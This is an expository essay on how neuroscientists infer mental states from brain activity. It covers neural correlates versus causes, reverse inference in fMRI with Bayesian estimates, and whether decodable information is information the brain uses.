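# Inferring mental content from neural activity: correlation, causation and the reading of internal states

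## What is a neural correlate, and what more would make it a cause?

A neural correlate is brain activity that varies reliably with a stimulus, a mental state such as pain, or a piece of behaviour. Neuroscientists look for such activity by recording from the brain while a person or an animal perceives, decides or acts. They often describe what they find in psychological terms, as a record of what the subject saw or as the process that produced its decision. These descriptions need more evidence than the recording, because two things can vary together without either causing the other.

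### One neuron before an eye movement

Shadlen and Newsome (1996), in *Motion perception*, recorded from single neurons while monkeys judged which way a cloud of flickering dots was moving. Some of the dots drifted together, left or right, while the others jumped about at random. The dots vanished after two seconds, and after a further delay of up to a second the monkey reported the direction by looking at a target on the left or the right. The neurons were in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal lobe that receives signals from motion-sensitive visual areas and sends signals to structures that move the eyes. The researchers put one target inside the patch of space where the neuron responded most strongly. A neuron whose patch was on the right fired strongly before the monkey looked right and weakly before it looked left. The difference typically emerged within half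 a second of the dots' appearance, well before the eyes moved. With the clearest neurons, an experimenter could generally predict the choice by listening to the cell over a loudspeaker.

On some trials no dots drifted together, so the display favoured neither side, yet the firing still differed with the monkey's choice. This suggests that the neuron was not simply responding to the display. The firing also does not look like a simple command to the eye muscles. Such a command should depend only on where the eyes will move, but the difference in firing grew faster and larger when more of the dots drifted together. Across 47 neurons, the difference was also smaller on trials where the monkey chose wrongly. Shadlen and Newsome concluded that the activity lies somewhere between seeing and moving, and wrote cautiously that the signals "may comprise a neural correlate of the decision process".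 They had selected neurons that already fired in anticipation of eye movements in a simpler memory task, so some predictive firing was expected.

At least four accounts fit a correlation like this one:

- The firing helps to cause the choice. A few extra spikes on a given trial push the animal towards the right-hand target.
- The firing results from the choice. Some other area settles the matter, and a signal about the outcome then reaches LIP.
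- The firing and the choice share a cause. A habit of looking right, say, raises the neuron's firing by one route and moves the eyes by another.
- The firing is part of what deciding consists in. There is then no separate decision for the neuron to cause or to follow, because activity in cells like it is the deciding.

They can also hold in combination. Physiologists have met the same difficulty one step earlier in the visual pathway, in the middle temporal area (MT), where neurons respond to visual motion. They measure choice probability, which Urai and Murphy (2016) describe in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities* as how well one can predict the monkey's choices from a neuron's firing. The prediction is better than chance even across repeats of an identical stimulus. At first researchers thought that random fluctuations in these sensory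 neurons tipped the decision. Later results pointed to a signal that travels back from the decision to the sensory areas, and the interpretation has "grown murkier", as *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* puts it. In one monkey, that study found that the choice signal in V2 appeared early and stayed level, which suggests activity that feeds into the decision, while the time course in neighbouring V1 strongly suggested feedback.

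The connections between neurons make these correlations even harder to interpret. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* describes three arrangements that would each give neurons A, B and C a measurable choice probability. All three neurons may receive a common sensory input, all three may receive a common feedback signal from a more central site, or A alone may receive the signal and pass it on to B and C. An experimenter recording from B would find a correlation in each case. Neurons also share much of their random variability, as *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT* notes, so a cell may correlate with the choice merely because it fluctuates along with cells that influence the choice.

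Huk and Meister (2012) raise a related doubt about LIP in *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*. When the monkey is going to look towards a neuron's patch of the visual field, the neuron's average firing rises while the monkey watches the dots, and it rises faster when the motion is clearer. This closely resembles the running tally in the drift-diffusion model, a mathematical account in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound and the subject responds. But the resemblance does not show whether LIP neurons add up the evidence or receive a total that other neurons have computed.

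Correlates of action are also very common. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) pooled recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. Each mouse turned a wheel to bring an image to the centre of a screen. Probes in 279 brain areas recorded 621,733 units, of which 75,708 passed the tests for well-isolated single neurons. Activity correlated with the coming movement almost everywhere in the brain. Decisions may be more spread out than most people supposed, but a correlate found almost everywhere does little to identify the neurons that make the choice.

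### What the instruments measure

In single-cell recording, a fine electrode close to a neuron picks up its spikes, the brief electrical pulses it uses to signal to other neurons. The timing is accurate to about a millisecond, but the recording covers only a tiny fraction of the brain. Newer probes sample many cells at once. For example, *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, which uses a later version of the dots task, draws on 164 LIP neurons from two monkeys, with simultaneous recordings from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to move the eyes. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Each voltage is a sum over very many neurons, precise in time but hard to trace to a source. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen rather than electrical activity. These changes lag neural activity by seconds and are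 measured in small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many cells.

These differences affect what researchers can infer about content from a correlate. In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, Chalmers (2000) thought single-cell work in monkeys was more informative than human imaging, because an experimenter could first establish what a cell responds to and then monitor it, whereas a scan usually showed only that a region was active. His objection is somewhat weaker now that researchers routinely train classifiers on fMRI patterns.

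### Setting a variable from outside

All these instruments measure activity without setting it. This matters on the interventionist account of causation, under which X causes Y if setting X from outside would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the point with a barometer. A falling needle predicts a storm because low atmospheric pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down by hand would not make a storm more likely.

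The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses a notation that distinguishes the two situations. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when an intervention sets X to x. In Pearl's models, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. If X and Y have a common cause and no other connection, P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y).

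Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose that the monkey starts half its trials with a leaning to the right and half with a leaning to the left. With a rightward leaning the neuron fires strongly on 90% of trials and the monkey looks right on 80%. With a leftward leaning the figures are 10% and 20%. Suppose also that the firing has no influence on the eyes, and that it tells nothing about the choice once the leaning is known. Nine in ten of the trials with strong firing then come from a rightward leaning, so

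P(right | strong firing) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

After weak firing the figure is 0.26, and anyone who had only the recordings would think the neuron a good predictor, which it is. Now let the experimenter force strong firing on every trial. The leanings remain half and half, and

P(right | do(strong firing)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50,

which is how often the monkey looked right before anyone touched the neuron.

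Manipulating a neuron counts as an intervention in this sense only if it meets four conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. First, the manipulation must completely control the neuron's firing, so that the usual causes no longer affect it. Second, it must affect the choice only through that firing. A drug trial breaks this rule when patients recover because they believe in the pill, and a stimulating current would break it by exciting neighbouring cells that move the eyes. Third, the manipulation must not depend on anything that affects the choice separately. A person who reads the air pressure and sets a barometer needle to match will find that the needle's position still correlates with storms. Fourth, the manipulation must leave the other causes of the choice unchanged. All four conditions mention causes, so they cannot define causation without presupposing it, but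 they do let an experimenter use some causal knowledge to gain more.

If the LIP neuron's firing helps to cause the choice, forcing it to fire will make rightward looks more frequent. If the firing results from the choice, or merely shares a cause with it, their frequency will not change. The firing might instead be part of deciding. In that case it would not cause the decision, because a cause and its effect have to be distinct events, but it could still cause the eye movement. Pedalling, similarly, is part of riding a bicycle and does not cause the riding, although it does cause the rider to arrive. An experiment that measured only eye movements could not distinguish this case from one in which the firing came earlier and caused the decision.

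### Causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient

In the stated circumstances, a condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome does not occur without it, and sufficient if the outcome occurs with it. A cause need not be either, though people easily assume that it must be one or both.

A gardener goes away for August and the plants die. The failure to water them caused the death, because they would have lived if someone had watered them. Such a failure isn't necessary for plants of that kind to die, since slugs can kill well-watered ones, and it isn't sufficient, since the plants would have survived a wet August. It becomes both necessary and sufficient if the circumstances include a dry month and no slugs, so the definitions have to include "in the stated circumstances". A neuron's firing may be even further from being necessary or sufficient. If forcing the neuron to fire raised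 the share of rightward looks from 50% to 55%, the firing would be a cause of the monkey's choice, even though the monkey often looks right without it and often looks left with it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a failure to act can be a cause. Some hold that a cause must transfer energy or some similar quantity to its effect, so a gardener who goes on holiday does not cause the unwatered plants to die. Interventionists count the failure as a cause because watering the plants would have kept them alive. The interventionist view is more useful for studying brains because neurons often inhibit other neurons, and a neuron that silences an inhibitor can make a third neuron fire without transferring anything to it.

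Sufficiency does not entail causation either. If a barometer never erred, a storm would follow every drop of its needle. The drop would be sufficient for the storm in that sense, but it would not cause the storm.

### The neural correlate of consciousness

The definition of a neural correlate of consciousness, or NCC, uses that plain sense. The biologists Francis Crick and Christof Koch helped launch the modern search for it. Closer To Truth's *Crick and Koch's Neural Correlates of Consciousness* defines the NCC as the minimum brain activity jointly sufficient, "and probably necessary", for a specific conscious perception. Chalmers dropped the necessity requirement. He argued that the brain might have two systems that are each sufficient for pain, either of which can be active without the other. Both would deserve to count as correlates of pain, though neither would be necessary for it.

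Sufficiency alone is too weak a requirement, because the state of the whole brain is sufficient for any experience a person has. The correlate must therefore also be minimal, with no smaller part that would be sufficient. But a minimal system may not be sufficient by itself. Inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, is a candidate for the correlate of visual experience, yet hardly anyone thinks it would produce any visual experience if a surgeon removed it and kept it active in a jar. Chalmers therefore defines an NCC as a minimal neural system whose states map onto states of consciousness, where each neural state is sufficient for the corresponding conscious state under conditions C. As a first attempt, he takes conditions C to cover a normally functioning brain, allowing unusual stimuli and limited brain stimulation but excluding lesions. The minimal system can thus depend on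 the rest of the brain to work.

Unusual stimuli are useful because in everyday vision the retina, the primary visual cortex and the inferior temporal cortex all track what a person sees, since they lie along one causal chain. Experimenters can break this agreement by showing a different picture to each eye, so that perception alternates between the two. When Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues did this with monkeys, most cells in primary visual cortex kept following the pictures, while nearly all the relevant cells in inferior temporal cortex followed what the monkey reported. An area that does not track the experience in these experiments may still be an important link in the chain that leads to it.

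None of this makes an NCC a cause of experience. When Chalmers calls a neural state sufficient, he means that the conscious state always accompanies it over a certain range of cases. The neural activity might produce the experience, or the two might be the same thing described differently, and he treats whether consciousness reduces to its correlates as a separate question. His definition remains the standard one. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”*, describes minimal sufficiency without necessity as the widely accepted reading, though he argues that it may be unsatisfactory. Kleiner (2025), in *On the Logic of Measuring Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, still takes the work of Crick and Koch and of Chalmers as the canonical starting point.

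### "Epiphenomenal" and "representation"

The word "epiphenomenal" is used for two different claims. A physiologist who calls a neural signal epiphenomenal means that it accompanies a particular behaviour without contributing to it, which an intervention can test. LIP has been suspected of this because silencing it did not affect motion discrimination in work that *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* reviews, although silencing it did reduce free choices towards one side. A signal that has no effect in one task can therefore matter in another, and it might also contribute to learning or a later choice. A philosopher who calls experience epiphenomenal means that physical events cause it and that it has no effects on anything. Evidence that an LIP signal is epiphenomenal in the physiologist's sense would leave open whether the monkey's experience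 of the dots has any effects.

"Representation" needs similar care, because a state can carry information that nothing in the system uses. A forester can learn about past rainfall from tree rings, but the tree doesn't use that information. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature of the room, and the bend switches the heating on or off. The strip represents the temperature because it is an internal state that carries information about the temperature, and the thermostat uses it because it carries that information. The simplest way to assign content to a neuron is by its receptive field, the range of stimuli that make it fire, but this covers only the information the neuron carries. Chalmers mentions a fuller definition that would also cover use, by including the cells the neuron acts on and the behaviour its activity typically leads to. Recordings from the LIP neuron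 establish that its firing carries information about where the monkey will look. The experimenter at the loudspeaker could use that information, but showing that the monkey's brain also uses it takes further evidence.

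## How strongly does an active brain region point to a mental process?

The researchers who recorded from LIP knew what their monkeys were doing because they had trained them to do it. But scientists who scan human brains often infer a mental process from activity in a region, because earlier studies found the same region active during that process. This is called reverse inference. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of it in imaging papers.

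In one of Poldrack's examples, people in a scanner played an economic game in which they could punish partners who had cheated them. When the punishment was effective, the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, was active. Other studies had linked the striatum to reward, so the researchers inferred that punishing cheats was rewarding. Another team found more striatal activity in rats while they suckled pups than after a dose of cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. In the slides for a talk, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack quotes a 2007 claim that pictures of the American politician Fred Thompson raised activity in the inferior frontal cortex, "a brain structure associated with empathy", but that region also includes Broca's area, which most textbooks associate with language.

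Activity in a brain region does not by itself prove that a particular mental process is occurring. A region that becomes active whenever process M occurs may also become active without M, just as influenza causes fever but a patient with a fever may have something else. The inference would be valid if the region were active only during M, but few regions are that specialised. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025) warns newcomers to brain imaging that pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention.

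### Broca's area and language

A deductively invalid argument can still provide evidence, and Poldrack used Bayes' rule to work out how much. Let A stand for activity in the region and M for the mental process:

P(M | A) = P(A | M) P(M) / [P(A | M) P(M) + P(A | not M) P(not M)]

P(M) is the prior, or base rate, which is the probability that M occurs in this task before anyone looks at the scan. P(M | A) is the posterior, the probability of M once the activity is known. The Bayes factor, P(A | M) / P(A | not M), measures how selective the region is for M. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. If the region is equally likely to be active with or without M, the Bayes factor is 1 and the scan doesn't change the odds.

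To estimate the ratio for Broca's area and language, Poldrack searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point in the left inferior frontal gyrus that an earlier study had found active when people processed the sounds and meanings of words. He then counted the comparisons that reported activity inside it.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
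|---|---|---|
| Active in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| Not active in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |

The cube was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. The Bayes factor is therefore about 2.3. With a prior of 0.5,

P(language | active) = (0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69.

By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, and strong evidence starts at 10. A prior of 0.5 is also generous. Researchers usually turn to reverse inference to explain activity they did not expect, in a task that they did not design to engage the process in question. If they had thought language only 10% likely, the same activity would give

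P(language | active) = (0.191 × 0.1) / (0.191 × 0.1 + 0.085 × 0.9) = 0.20.

The odds would still be four to one against language as the explanation. Someone who began with a probability of 0.9 would reach 0.95, but most of that confidence would come from knowing the task. Moving from 0.1 to 0.9 would require a Bayes factor of 81.

The size of the region matters too. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of different widths around the same point. The last two columns below show the probabilities obtained by applying his Bayes factors to the two priors.

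| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Posterior from 0.5 | Posterior from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

Smaller regions are more selective, but Broca's area, as researchers commonly outline it, has about the volume of a 28 mm cube. Knowing only that Broca's area was active therefore gives a reader evidence near the weak end of the table.

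These figures are rough. The 8.5% depends on which other tasks scientists had chosen to study and enter in the database, and on how those tasks were labelled. People may silently name pictures or rehearse words during a task that BrainMap does not label as language, and each such case makes the region look less selective than it is. Poldrack thought the categories were too coarse, and that strong reverse inference would require a detailed catalogue of mental processes.

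### What large databases changed

Five years later, Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues (2011) automated the counting with Neurosynth, introduced in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data*. The software extracted 100,953 activation coordinates from the tables of 3,489 imaging papers and recorded which terms each paper used more than once per thousand words. For any term, such as "pain", it could map P(activation | term) and P(term | activation), the latter with the prior P(term) fixed at 0.5.

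The two kinds of map differed considerably. Studies of working memory consistently reported activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but the most selective regions were in the anterior prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex. For pain, the most consistent activity in the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the temporal lobe, was at the front, but the most selective was at the back. Several frontal regions were consistently active in studies of pain or emotion, but activity there slightly lowered the probability that a study concerned either one, because it was even more common in studies of other things. Many researchers had presumably been reading such activity as a sign of pain or emotion.

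Neurosynth also made new mistakes possible. In 2015 the psychologists Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used its maps to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, is selective for pain. Their claim rested largely on the observation that "pain" was the dominant term for the region in the site's "reverse inference" maps. Wager, Atlas and colleagues replied in *Pain in the ACC?* (2016) that cells there also respond during foraging, attention and the expectation of reward. Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, also rejected the claim in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*.

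Those maps showed z-scores, which measure the strength of the evidence that a term and a region are associated at all. A region can have a high z-score without being very selective, as Poldrack's Broca counts show. A standard test for a difference between the two percentages, treating the comparisons as independent, gives a z-score of about 8.5. That is overwhelming evidence of an association, yet activity in the cube only slightly more than doubles the odds of language. Neurosynth's *Frequently Asked Questions* now calls these images "association test" maps and describes the earlier label as a mistake. It also states that the software cannot tell increases in activity from decreases, and that if scientists tend to look for emotion in the amygdala, the database will reflect that bias.

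Whole patterns of activity are more informative than single regions. Yarkoni and colleagues trained a classifier on the published studies and applied it to 281 scans of individual people who had been doing a working-memory task, looking at unpleasant photographs or feeling painful heat. It correctly identified 94% of the working-memory scans, 70% of the emotion scans and 65% of the pain scans, compared with 33% for guessing. It wrongly labelled only 2% of the other scans as pain, so a "pain" label multiplied the odds of pain by about 30. But the classifier had only these three categories to choose from. A person outside the laboratory might be disgusted, startled or straining to lift something, and the 2% figure doesn't show how often the classifier would mistake those states for pain.

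In *Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function*, Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson (2009) trained a classifier on brain scans from some people and used it to identify which of eight tasks other people were performing. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. But a classifier can achieve this by detecting the brain's response to the pictures on the screen or the movement of the finger that pressed the button. Koyejo and Poldrack point out in *Decoding Cognitive Processes from Functional MRI* that even a well-designed task engages several processes at once. Identifying the task therefore does not show which of those processes the classifier detected.

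Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, therefore set a harder test. They gathered scans of 837 people from 30 studies, gave each scan several labels, and used a classifier to predict the labels for studies it had not been trained on. This worked for most labels, but less well than for new people in familiar studies, which suggests that part of what a classifier learns is specific to an experiment. The labels, such as "faces", "words", "left foot" and "calculation", more often described what people saw or did than what went on in their minds. Too few of the studies shared any higher-level process for the method to work on such processes, and the researchers call the labelling of complex processes "often contentious". If psychologists disagree about whether a task involves working memory when they write the labels, a classifier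 trained on those labels can't resolve the disagreement.

Current practice can be less rigorous than this. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (2026) cites the difficulty of reverse inference to justify using Neurosynth's decoder. The decoder ranks terms by how closely their maps correlate with a new map, and the researchers picked four "relevant" terms from the top twenty. A correlation between maps is not a posterior probability, and picking the relevant terms reintroduces some of the informal judgement that the databases were supposed to replace.

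### Can a narrower question rescue the inference?

The psychologist Florian Hutzler argued in 2014 that critics had become too pessimistic. BrainMap pools every sort of task, but an experimenter knows which task the subject was doing. Poldrack had already said that the prior depends on the task, and Hutzler made the probabilities of activation depend on it too. An experimenter who asks people to read words can then ignore the fact that music also activates Broca's area. Suppose that in one reading task the area were active in 60% of cases when readers sounded the words out and in 10% when they did not. The Bayes factor would be 6, which would raise a prior of 0.5 to 0.86.

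Restricting the inference to one task is an improvement, and careful researchers probably reason this way already. But estimating the 60% and the 10% requires studies of that same task with some independent way of telling whether people sounded out the words, and such studies rarely exist for a new task. The restriction can also weaken the inference, since a region that is selective across all tasks may be active throughout this one.

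The philosopher Edouard Machery, also writing in 2014, does without the prior. On his account, activity supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. This suits psychologists with two rival theories of one task, who need to know only whether the activity is more likely if people are, say, picturing a scene than if they are describing it to themselves. They do not need to know everything else the region does, or to estimate P(A | not M), which lumps together every process other than M.

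Machery's account vindicates many published claims that a scan favours one theory over another, but not claims that a particular mental process occurred. In the Broca example, the activity favours language by 2.3 to 1 whatever the prior, so someone can accept that ratio and still rightly believe that language is improbable. A third process that neither theory mentions may also fit the scan better than both.

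Others treat reverse inference as inference to the best explanation. Poldrack himself notes that philosophers since Charles Peirce have considered such reasoning essential to discovery, and that neuroscientists are looking for mechanisms rather than deductive laws. On this view, an unexpected activation suggests a hypothesis, which researchers must test with other evidence. Poldrack (2008) therefore recommended using reverse inference mainly to prompt further experiments.

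The best explanation for activity in a brain region may only be the best anyone has thought of. Early studies found that the anterior cingulate responds to cognitive conflict, such as having to suppress a habitual answer, and many papers then took activity there as a sign of conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development* describes later work showing that effort activates the same area without any conflict. The article still calls a blanket rejection of reverse inference unwarranted.

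Research on moral judgement shows how hard it can be to find good supporting evidence for such an inference. Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people who were considering dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others. They took differences in activity in three brain regions as signs of emotion, and supported this interpretation with reaction times. People were slower to call such personal acts appropriate than inappropriate, but showed the opposite pattern for impersonal dilemmas. Poldrack considered the scans and reaction times together stronger evidence than the scans alone. Yet *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) counts reverse inference among the failings of Greene's theory, and draws on Klein's objection that these regions serve too many functions for their activity to distinguish emotion from deliberation.

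Many psychologists assumed that activity in certain prefrontal regions reflects how well a person can regulate emotion, in the sense of calming it by thinking differently about its cause. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* (2026) pooled 40 fMRI datasets with 2,175 participants and compared this activity with three measures of the ability: questionnaires, people's ratings of their feelings during the task, and reductions in amygdala activity. None showed the expected link with prefrontal activity. The three measures also didn't agree with one another, so part of the problem may be the assumption that they measure a single ability. The prefrontal regions were also active while people were generating emotions, so their activity would be a poor sign of regulation even if the ability had been measured perfectly.

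### Prediction without explanation

The philosophers Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan accept that single regions do too many things to point to a particular mental process, and propose using patterns of brain activity instead. A researcher trains a classifier on activity recorded while people engage in each of two candidate processes, then applies it to activity from the disputed task in the same experiment. This method doesn't require assuming that any region has only one function.

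In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf replies that patterns can also have several functions. He discusses a 2009 experiment in which André Knops and his colleagues trained a classifier to tell left from right eye movements using activity in part of the parietal lobe, which it did with about 70% accuracy. They then applied it, unchanged, to people doing arithmetic, and it labelled 61% of additions "right" and 49% of subtractions "left". Knops and his colleagues concluded that the region takes part in both eye movements and arithmetic. If so, a "rightward" pattern might indicate an eye movement, some component of addition, or a more abstract operation common to both. The classifier also transferred only weakly to arithmetic. It labelled 51% of subtractions "right", so an addition was only 1.2 times as likely as a subtraction to get that label.

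Weiskopf's main argument would apply even to a perfect classifier. He distinguishes predictive reverse inference, which claims only that the activity makes the process probable, from functional reverse inference, which adds that this is because the activity's function is to carry out the process. He compares merely predictive activity to a biomarker in medicine. Doctors can reliably detect diabetes from a form of haemoglobin that accumulates when blood sugar is high, but this haemoglobin does not cause the diabetes, and measuring it does not explain how the body regulates sugar. An explanation of what a brain region does would have to describe what it receives, how it transforms this and what it passes on, but a classifier can work without that information. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf observes that the same methods sort handwriting and recognise faces, where nobody thinks the features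 they rely on cause the label.

Del Pinal and Nathan might not mind, since they want to know which processes a task engages, not how the brain implements them. They are right for some purposes. Weiskopf grants that a neural signature of lying could be useful to a court without revealing how the brain produces a lie. A court would still need the signature to be selective. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025) likewise argues that a pattern found in anxious people identifies anxiety only if other states do not produce it.

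Suppose a region were so selective that P(M | A) was 0.99. An observer who saw the activity could confidently say that M was occurring, but not that the activity produced it. Weiskopf imagines one neural process that carries out M and also triggers a second process as a by-product. If the second reliably accompanies the first, it predicts M just as well, but blocking it would not affect M. Bayes' rule gives 0.99 for either process because it uses only how often the activity and M occur together. A region can therefore have a high P(M | A) even when P(M | do(A)) is no higher than P(M), as with the invented neuron that predicted a monkey's choice without influencing it.

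## Is information that can be decoded also information the brain uses?

Researchers train classifiers on brain activity to find out what a region represents. Decoding means predicting a stimulus, a mental state or a response from a pattern of neural activity. If a classifier can predict from activity in a woman's visual cortex whether she is looking at a face or a shoe, then that activity carries information about which one she is seeing. This doesn't show that her visual cortex represents faces and shoes, because the brain may not use that information, just as a tree doesn't use the information about rainfall in its rings.

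### How pattern decoding works

Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) used fMRI to scan people looking at faces, houses, cats, bottles, scissors, shoes, chairs and scrambled pictures in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*. Researchers still use these data to try out new software, and a typical analysis has four steps.

1. Measure the patterns. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records a response from each. In the version of the data that *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* analyses, six people each completed 12 runs and saw every category for 24 seconds per run, which gives 96 patterns per person.
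2. Choose a region. Here it is the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, which helps people to recognise objects.
3. Train a classifier. A pattern across N voxels is a list of numbers, x₁ to x_N, or a point in a space with N dimensions. A linear classifier computes the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Nx_N, and chooses one category if the sum exceeds a threshold and another if it does not. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold to separate patterns whose categories the experimenter already knows. With eight categories, the toolbox trains a separate classifier for each pair.
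4. Test it on held-out data. The software trains on 11 runs, predicts the categories in the twelfth, and repeats this until every run has served as the test. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

If a region has more voxels than there are training patterns, a linear classifier can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even when the labels are random. Only its accuracy on held-out patterns shows that the activity carries information about the categories.

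Haxby's team checked whether the pattern of brain activity for a category, such as shoes, in one half of a person's data correlated better with the pattern for the same category in the other half than with the patterns for other categories. Each category produced a distinct pattern. The researchers could still identify the category after they excluded the regions that responded most strongly to it, and regions that responded most strongly to a single category still contained patterns that distinguished all eight categories. These results challenged the view that the fusiform face area, a patch of ventral temporal cortex that responds strongly to faces, is a module devoted to them. Haxby later told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the study had revealed representations of faces, animals and objects distributed across the visual cortex.

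Distinct patterns alone are not enough to support that conclusion. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained a computer model of object recognition on six categories of photographs and applied pattern analysis to the layer where it encodes objects. The results agreed with both Haxby's findings and those of a 2002 study that had seemed to contradict them. If one model with one way of encoding objects can produce both sets of findings, neither set can establish how the brain encodes objects.

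### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, gave a name to the inference that many researchers draw from such results. The decoder's dictum is that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. As with the metal strip in the thermostat, a representation has to be used and not merely carry information. Ritchie and his co-authors reconstruct the case for the dictum roughly as follows:

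1. If a classifier can distinguish two conditions from patterns of activity, the patterns carry information about the conditions.
2. If a group of neurons represents something, there must be a way to decode it from their activity, because other neurons have to do so.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format that the rest of the system can use.
4. A linear classifier resembles the brain's own way of reading its signals, since a neuron also adds up weighted inputs.
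5. So if a linear classifier can decode some information, that information is probably in a format the brain can use, and the pattern represents it.

The fourth premise prevents absurd results. The cells that carry signals out of the eye contain all the visual information that the brain can act on. A sufficiently powerful classifier could therefore name the objects in a scene from the eye's activity alone, but nobody thinks that the eye represents those objects. For this reason, most researchers use linear classifiers, which they expect to find only information that another neuron could read.

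Ritchie and his co-authors reject the fourth premise. A linear classifier may well perform the same kind of calculation as a neuron, but it will use any difference in activity that helps to separate the conditions, whether or not anything in the brain responds to that difference.

A classifier can be accurate even when each voxel carries little information. In a hypothetical example, each voxel responds slightly more to leftward than to rightward motion, and d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the voxel's random variation. If the two directions are equally common, the best possible guess is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 0.2, a guess from one voxel is right 54% of the time. If 100 such voxels vary independently, adding their responses multiplies d by √100, so d becomes 2 and accuracy rises to 84%. The slight preferences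 might come from the arrangement of blood vessels in the tissue, which neurons don't use as information.

Classifiers can also exploit the timing of an experiment. If participants see all the pictures of one category in one block and all those of another in a later block, slow drifts in the recording will also differ between the categories. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, describe a re-examination of an early EEG dataset with 40 picture categories, in which accuracy fell to chance once the pictures appeared in rapid, mixed order.

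Ritchie and his co-authors cite several studies and reviews by founders of the method that rely on the dictum or come close to it, which is evidence against the reply that working scientists never believed it. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* (2026) continues the habit by reporting classifier accuracy as an evaluation of the "coding" of information. Some decoding papers avoid the dictum. When Harrison and Tong decoded a remembered stimulus from the primary visual cortex (V1), for example, the usual conclusion was that V1 helps to hold visual information in memory, which is a claim about what the area does.

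Another reply makes the dictum true by definition. The neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Rogier Kievit call a property explicitly represented if a linear combination of the neurons' activities can read it out. On this definition, the information only has to be available for use, since a single further neuron could in principle extract it. Recordings from individual neurons can help show that information is available in this sense, but an fMRI classifier can't, because its inputs are voxels and no neuron receives a voxel as input.

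### Evidence from the visual cortex

The dictum should work well in V1, the part of the cortex that physiologists understand best. Neurons there respond to edges at particular orientations, and those with similar preferences lie together in columns. Classifiers can decode the tilt of a striped pattern from fMRI activity in V1, so here the dictum leads to a true conclusion. Yet it is unclear why the decoding works. The columns are on a scale of about 2 mm in humans, while a typical voxel is more than 2 mm along each side, so a voxel should blend several preferences.

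Researchers have proposed at least three explanations for how a classifier can decode the orientation of stripes from voxels in V1. Some voxels may contain slightly more columns that prefer one orientation than another. The decoding may instead depend on a much coarser bias in V1's map of the visual field, such as a stronger response to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. Or the edges of the striped patch may produce different activity when the stripes are tilted differently. If either of the last two explanations is right, the classifier could succeed without using the fine arrangement of columns. Scientists know that V1 represents orientation mainly from other evidence.

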